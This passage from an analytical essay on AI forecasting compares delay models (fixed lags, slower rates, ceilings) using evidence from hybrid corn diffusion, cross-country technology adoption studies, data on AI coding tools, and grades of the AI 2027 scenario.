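where F is the published forecast and G is the forecast if there is a slowdown. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a pause that delays every possible arrival date by two years. Halstead's chance for January 2029 without a pause is 50%. With a pause, it is his original chance for January 2027, which is 10%. The unconditional chance is then

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%.

This calculation assumes that a pause is equally likely however fast AI progresses, but rapid progress might make one more likely. Lifland and colleagues themselves called for an industry-wide pause in November because they expected AI to take over AI research soon. If governments or companies respond this way, the condition is most likely to fail in the earliest simulated futures, so p should be higher for those than for the rest.

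In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also separates the condition from the forecast. He puts the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and notes that his dates would move later if companies or governments limited the pace of development or paused it.

The timing of a slowdown also determines whether it changes takeoff's start date or its duration. If takeoff would normally last from January 2028 to January 2029, a two-year pause starting in 2026 could delay both dates and leave the duration at one year. A two-year pause starting in mid-2028 would not delay the start, but takeoff would last three years if nobody made progress during the pause.

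## Evidence on which form fits

The forecasters described so far chose among lags, slower rates and ceilings mostly by judgment. Data can help with the choice, but only if there are several dates to compare with the baseline.

### What a few milestones can show

A forecast can combine a lag τ with a constant speed k:

T′ = t₀ + τ + (T − t₀) / k.

As before, T is a milestone's date in the baseline, T′ is its actual date and t₀ is the anchor date. In the earlier example, AI reaches the first milestone in year 5 instead of year 3, which fits both a lag of 2 years and a speed of 0.6.

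A second milestone helps because the lag cancels out of the time between the two:

1/k = (T₂′ − T₁′) / (T₂ − T₁).

Suppose AI reaches the second milestone in year 9 instead of year 6. Three years of baseline progress have taken 4 years, so k is 0.75. At that speed the first milestone would have come in year 4, so a 1-year lag accounts for the rest of its delay.

This calculation assumes that the speed stayed constant. The forecaster needs a third milestone to test that. If the assumption holds, a milestone that the baseline puts in year 9 should arrive in year 13. If it arrives in year 11, progress has sped up.

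Errors in the milestone dates make comparisons over short periods unreliable. If each date has a standard error of 3 months, the time between two of them has a standard error of about 4 months. At 75% of the baseline speed, that time is a third longer. For the extra time to be twice its standard error, the milestones have to be at least two years apart in the baseline, and the whole *AI 2027* scenario covers less than three years.

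Early growth is even weaker evidence about a ceiling, because a logistic curve looks almost exponential at first and few datasets cover enough of the curve to show where it will level off.

### Hybrid corn

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, had such a dataset. Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing inbred plants, and American farmers began to switch to it in the 1930s. Griliches took the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed each year in 31 states and 132 smaller districts, and fitted a logistic curve to each:

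P = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt))).

P is the share at time t, K is the ceiling, b sets the speed and a moves the curve earlier or later. Griliches found the ceiling by trial and error, plotting the data on special graph paper until they formed a straight line. He then estimated a and b by regression, leaving out data below 5% or above 95% of the ceiling. He counted the spread as starting when the curve reached 10% of its ceiling. His estimates give these results:

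| State | Start | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 9.8 | 94% |
| Texas | 1944 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 8.8 | 80% |

Compared with Iowa, Georgia started 12 years later, took twice as long and levelled off at 80%. Shifting Iowa's curve 12 years later would match Georgia's start but make the spread too fast and the ceiling too high.

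Areas that started adopting hybrid corn later also tended to adopt it more slowly. The correlation between start date and speed was −0.62 across states and −0.70 across districts. Profit explains much of this. Seed companies first entered areas where farmers grew a lot of corn close together, and farmers switched faster where hybrids added more to their income. Ceilings were lower where hybrids were not profitable on every field. A single cause can therefore produce a delay, slower growth and a lower ceiling together, which gives some support to forecasts in which later takeoffs are slower.

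Part of the delay came before farmers had a suitable hybrid to plant. A hybrid that did well in Iowa could fail in Georgia, so breeders had to develop new ones for each area, and good hybrids reached the South only in the mid-1940s. Griliches also found when hybrids first clearly outperformed ordinary corn in each area's official tests. Areas reached his starting point about two years after that on average, and in almost the same order. For hybrid corn, the lag between a working technology and the start of widespread use was thus fairly close to fixed, but the speed of the spread that followed varied threefold between states.

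Two of his districts show how a ceiling can be mistaken for a lag. Northeastern Nebraska and northeastern Wisconsin started within a month of each other and had almost the same speed, but their ceilings were 100% and 60%. The last column shows how much earlier Nebraska had reached the level Wisconsin was at on each date, according to the fitted curves.

| Year | Northeastern Nebraska | Northeastern Wisconsin | Wisconsin's apparent lag |
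|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 15% | 8% | 8 months |
| 1940 | 51% | 31% | 11 months |
| 1942 | 86% | 52% | 23 months |
| 1945 | 99% | 59% | 4.6 years |

Later data show that Wisconsin did not catch up, but an observer in 1940 could reasonably have concluded that it was about a year behind and would do so.

Even a ceiling that fits the data well can move. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) warned that better hybrids or a better market for corn would change the ceiling on adoption. In 1957 he had estimated ceilings between 53% and 60% for Louisiana, Mississippi and South Carolina, but by 1960 he expected the South to level off at about 70–80%.

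Like hybrid corn, AI often has to be adapted separately to each setting, so the distinction between late availability and slow acceptance applies to AI too, but the numbers for corn do not. Hybrid corn had one use, and a farmer could test it on part of a field and see the result the same year, whereas AI has many uses and its capabilities change while firms are still deciding whether to adopt it. AI's ceiling in any industry is therefore likely to move much more than corn's did.

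### Two centuries of new technologies

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) compared the spread of 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, across 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Their model estimates this lag from the shape of a country's curve. Use of a technology grows steeply at first and then more steadily, so a country whose curve is flattening quickly adopted the technology recently, even if it already uses it heavily. In the 2008 version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn estimate that steam and motor ships were adopted in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

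The method fails when the data do not show the bend. In the 2008 version, 836 of 1,278 combinations of country and technology gave usable estimates. Almost a third of all the combinations gave an adoption date more than ten years before the technology was invented. Some of these records started too late, and others were too noisy.

The average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that the technology was invented, so two technologies invented ten years apart reached the average country less than six years apart. This shows the lag shrinking from one technology to the next. The model assumes a constant lag for each technology in each country, so it cannot show whether a lag changed while that technology was spreading.

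Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries. They separated the adoption lag from the intensity of use, which is how much a country uses a technology once it arrives, given the country's income. A longer lag moves the curve to the right, while lower intensity permanently lowers it by a fixed percentage. The two effects look the same while growth is steady, so Comin and Mestieri use the bend in the curve to tell them apart.

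Over time, the lags converged and the intensities diverged. Their fitted trends give these typical values, where "Western" refers to 17 rich countries, including Japan:

| Year of invention | Adoption lag, Western countries | Adoption lag, other countries | Intensity of use in other countries, relative to Western ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
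| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

Poorer countries have nearly caught up with richer ones in how soon they adopt new technologies, but not in how intensively they use them. A forecaster who looked only at adoption lags would therefore underestimate the remaining gap. Comin and Mestieri calculate that changes in lags and intensity together account for about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between the two groups from 1820 to 2000. Differences in lags mattered most in the nineteenth century and differences in intensity in the twentieth.

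The study also offers some evidence on rate scaling. Its main estimates assume that a technology's curve has the same curvature in every country. When Comin and Mestieri let the curvature vary, they could not reject the common value in 94% of cases. This suggests that a lag and a discount describe most differences between countries fairly well, without a separate speed for each country. But the test may be too weak to detect different speeds, and Griliches found large differences in speed between American states.

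Part of that contrast may come from what the studies measured. Griliches measured the share of land planted with hybrids, which cannot exceed 100%. Comin and Mestieri measured quantities such as telephones or tonnes of steel, which can keep growing after everyone has adopted the technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, reports that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve once the data include intensity of use. A survey of AI adoption has the same limitation as Griliches's measure if it counts a firm as a user whether one employee uses AI or all of them do. The share of firms using AI could level off while their use of it kept growing quickly, or approach 100% while most firms hardly used it.

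The evidence on lags from more recent technologies is mixed. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) added mobile networks, electric cars, and solar and wind power to the earlier data. The average lag was 2 years for 4G networks, 37 for electric cars and 56 for solar power. For technologies invented since 1990, the gap in intensity between rich and poor countries narrowed. But the only such technologies in the data are three generations of mobile networks, and their intensity is measured by how many people live within reach of a signal, which is a poor guide to how much people use them.

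These lags also depend on what counts as the invention. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a silicon cell of 1954, long before it was cheap. Dating AI from the first neural networks of the 1950s would give a lag of many decades, while dating it from ChatGPT would give one of months. An average of 45 years is therefore weak evidence of how long firms will take to use an AI system after its release. The more useful lesson is that early arrival does not guarantee heavy use, which adds to the doubt about Latham-Proença's assumption that developing countries eventually receive the whole boost from AI.

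All these studies are about the spread of finished technologies, so they mainly concern impact takeoff. They would also apply to capabilities if AI progress had to wait for deployment, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

### Early data on AI at work

Software developers were among the first workers to adopt AI widely. GitHub Copilot, the first popular coding assistant based on a language model, came out in June 2022, so the start of adoption is easy to date.

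The speed is harder to measure. In surveys, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast at first and 4 times as fast seven months later, in April 2026. The gain over working without AI grew from 25% to 300%, doubling about every two months. Employees of an AI company may overestimate how much its products help them, but this bias would explain such a rise only if it had also grown. A METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it.

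Anthropic's annualised revenue has also risen steeply, growing about tenfold a year for several years up to August 2026. At that pace, it would go from $30 billion in early 2026 to $30 trillion by early 2029, more than half of the roughly $50 trillion that the world pays for labour. Growth has to slow before then, but the figures so far do not show at what level of revenue.

Work that depends on code can also speed up less than coding itself. In February, a survey of Anthropic's technical staff showed a median coding speedup of 2 times, but the AI Futures Project thought that AI software research as a whole had sped up much less, because researchers also have to wait for computing power.

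### More code, but few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the gain from AI remains after each stage of software production. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, and uses Microsoft's records to see when each developer first used an AI tool.

Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with apparent non-adopters at the same time would be misleading, because the latter might be using AI privately. As a check, they ran the same analysis on coding tools that do not use AI.

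The study covers three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code while a developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete whole tasks alone. Together, they had these effects:

| Measure of output | Level with all three kinds of tool, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
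| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference. Eastwood reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan School of Management, September 2026) that the researchers did not calculate an effect of autonomous agents on releases, because these agents cannot release software themselves. With only the first two kinds of tool, commits rose by 140%.

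Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review changes, test the product and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, so even a large supply of code does little to make up for missing review.

An elasticity this low implies a ceiling. Suppose coding and human review have equal weight in producing releases, and only coding improves. With the production function introduced earlier, making coding 2.4 times as productive raises output by 23%. Unlimited coding productivity would raise it by only 26%, so in this simple version, current tools have already brought developers most of the way to the limit.

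A slower rate could also produce the overall result. The separate estimates for each kind of tool even fit it better than a fixed ceiling does:

| Tool | Increase in commits | Increase in releases | Growth in releases as a share of growth in commits (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 36% | 10% | 0.31 |
| Interactive agents, added to autocomplete | about 70% | 20% | 0.34 |

If the ceiling were fixed, interactive agents should have added less to releases than autocomplete did for each percentage point of extra coding. They added about as much, probably because they also help with later stages, whereas autocomplete helps only with writing code. Help with later stages would raise the ceiling, and a ceiling that keeps rising as AI improves can look like growth at a constant, slower rate.

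A lag is also possible, since developers need time to turn new code into a finished product. Releases would then eventually rise by as much as commits, even if the tools didn't improve further. Autocomplete is some evidence against a lag of only a few months. Developers have had it since 2022, and its estimated effect on releases is still less than a third of its effect on commits. But if the study measured releases too soon after each developer adopted the tool, it would have missed products that take longer to finish.

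The three explanations give different forecasts if the next generation of tools doubles coding activity but leaves the later stages unchanged. The simple ceiling implies about 2% more releases. If the past ratio of about a third continues, releases rise by roughly 25%. With a lag, releases eventually double.

A new product still has to find users after release. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, though there was hardly any increase in one marketplace. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and more of the new apps have almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, which would keep their use low permanently, or people may need more time to discover them, which would only delay their use. The data cannot yet distinguish between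 these explanations.

The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which may face fewer of these obstacles. It can also measure quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Still, AI has advanced furthest in software, and even there a forecaster who assumed that final output rises in proportion to AI's performance on individual tasks would have overestimated AI's effect on output several times over.

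### Testing the *AI 2027* grades

The two grades of the *AI 2027* scenario offer a small test of whether a fixed delay or slowed growth better fits AI progress itself. The February grade from the AI Futures Project, about 65%, covers roughly the first 9 months after April 2025, and the August grade, about 75%, covers roughly the first 16 months.

With rate scaling, the grade stays constant at k. With a fixed lag, it rises over time, because the same delay becomes a smaller share of the period:

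grade = (t − τ) / t.

A grade of 65% after 9 months corresponds to a lag of 0.35 × 9 = 3.15 months. After 16 months, the same lag gives a grade of (16 − 3.15) / 16, or about 80%.

| | Grade after 9 months | Grade after 16 months | Speed between the two grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Fixed lag of about 3 months | 65% | 80% | 100% |
| Published grades | 65% | about 75% | 88% |

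The August figure is closer to the lag's prediction than to the constant rate's. Taken literally, the two grades fit an early delay of a little over 2 months followed by progress at 88% of the scenario's speed. The two forms give different dates for the rest of the scenario. A constant speed of 75% puts automated coding in August 2027 and superintelligence in October 2028, as calculated earlier. A 4-month lag, which fits the August grade equally well, puts them in May 2027 and April 2028.

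This is more an illustration of the method than a finding, because small changes in the grades reverse the result. Depending on how the grades are calculated, February's was between 58% and 84% and August's between 70% and 90%. Grades of 84% in February and 70% in August would mean that progress between the two dates ran at about half the scenario's speed. Grades of 58% and 90% would mean that it ran almost a third faster than the scenario.

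The two grades are also based on different sets of measures. The August set included a survey measure of public attention to AI, on which the scenario made its largest error. Public attention has little direct effect on how fast AI improves, so removing that measure would have raised the grade without any change in AI progress.

Even with the same measures, a rising grade would not prove that the friction was a lag, because AI progress may have sped up. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 would put the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the scenario. Progress that is behind schedule cannot get ahead of it under either a fixed lag or a constant slower rate.

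The forecasters' overestimate of research uplift in early 2025 could produce something like a lag. If uplift started a few months behind the scenario and then grew at the predicted speed, its grade would be low at first and rise later, even though growth had not slowed.

One benchmark, however, fits slowed growth better than a fixed delay. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 points in the first 3 months or so, to 85%. It rose 2.5 points in that time and another 6.5 in roughly the next 6 months, reaching 81% at the end of the year. That is about a fifth of the predicted speed at first and then about a quarter. With a fixed delay, the score would have risen at full speed once the delay was over and passed 85% well before the end of the year. But each point tends to be harder to gain as a score approaches 100%, so the benchmark's own ceiling may explain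 part of the slow rise.

A better test would grade the same measures separately at several dates. For each measure, the forecaster would plot the date on which AI reached each level against the scenario's date for that level. If the points form a line parallel to the scenario's but later, the measure has a fixed lag. A delay that starts at zero on the anchor date and grows steadily would indicate a slower rate, and one that grows faster and faster could be an early sign of a ceiling. Averaging the measures can hide these patterns, since one may be late, another slow and a third close to its limit.
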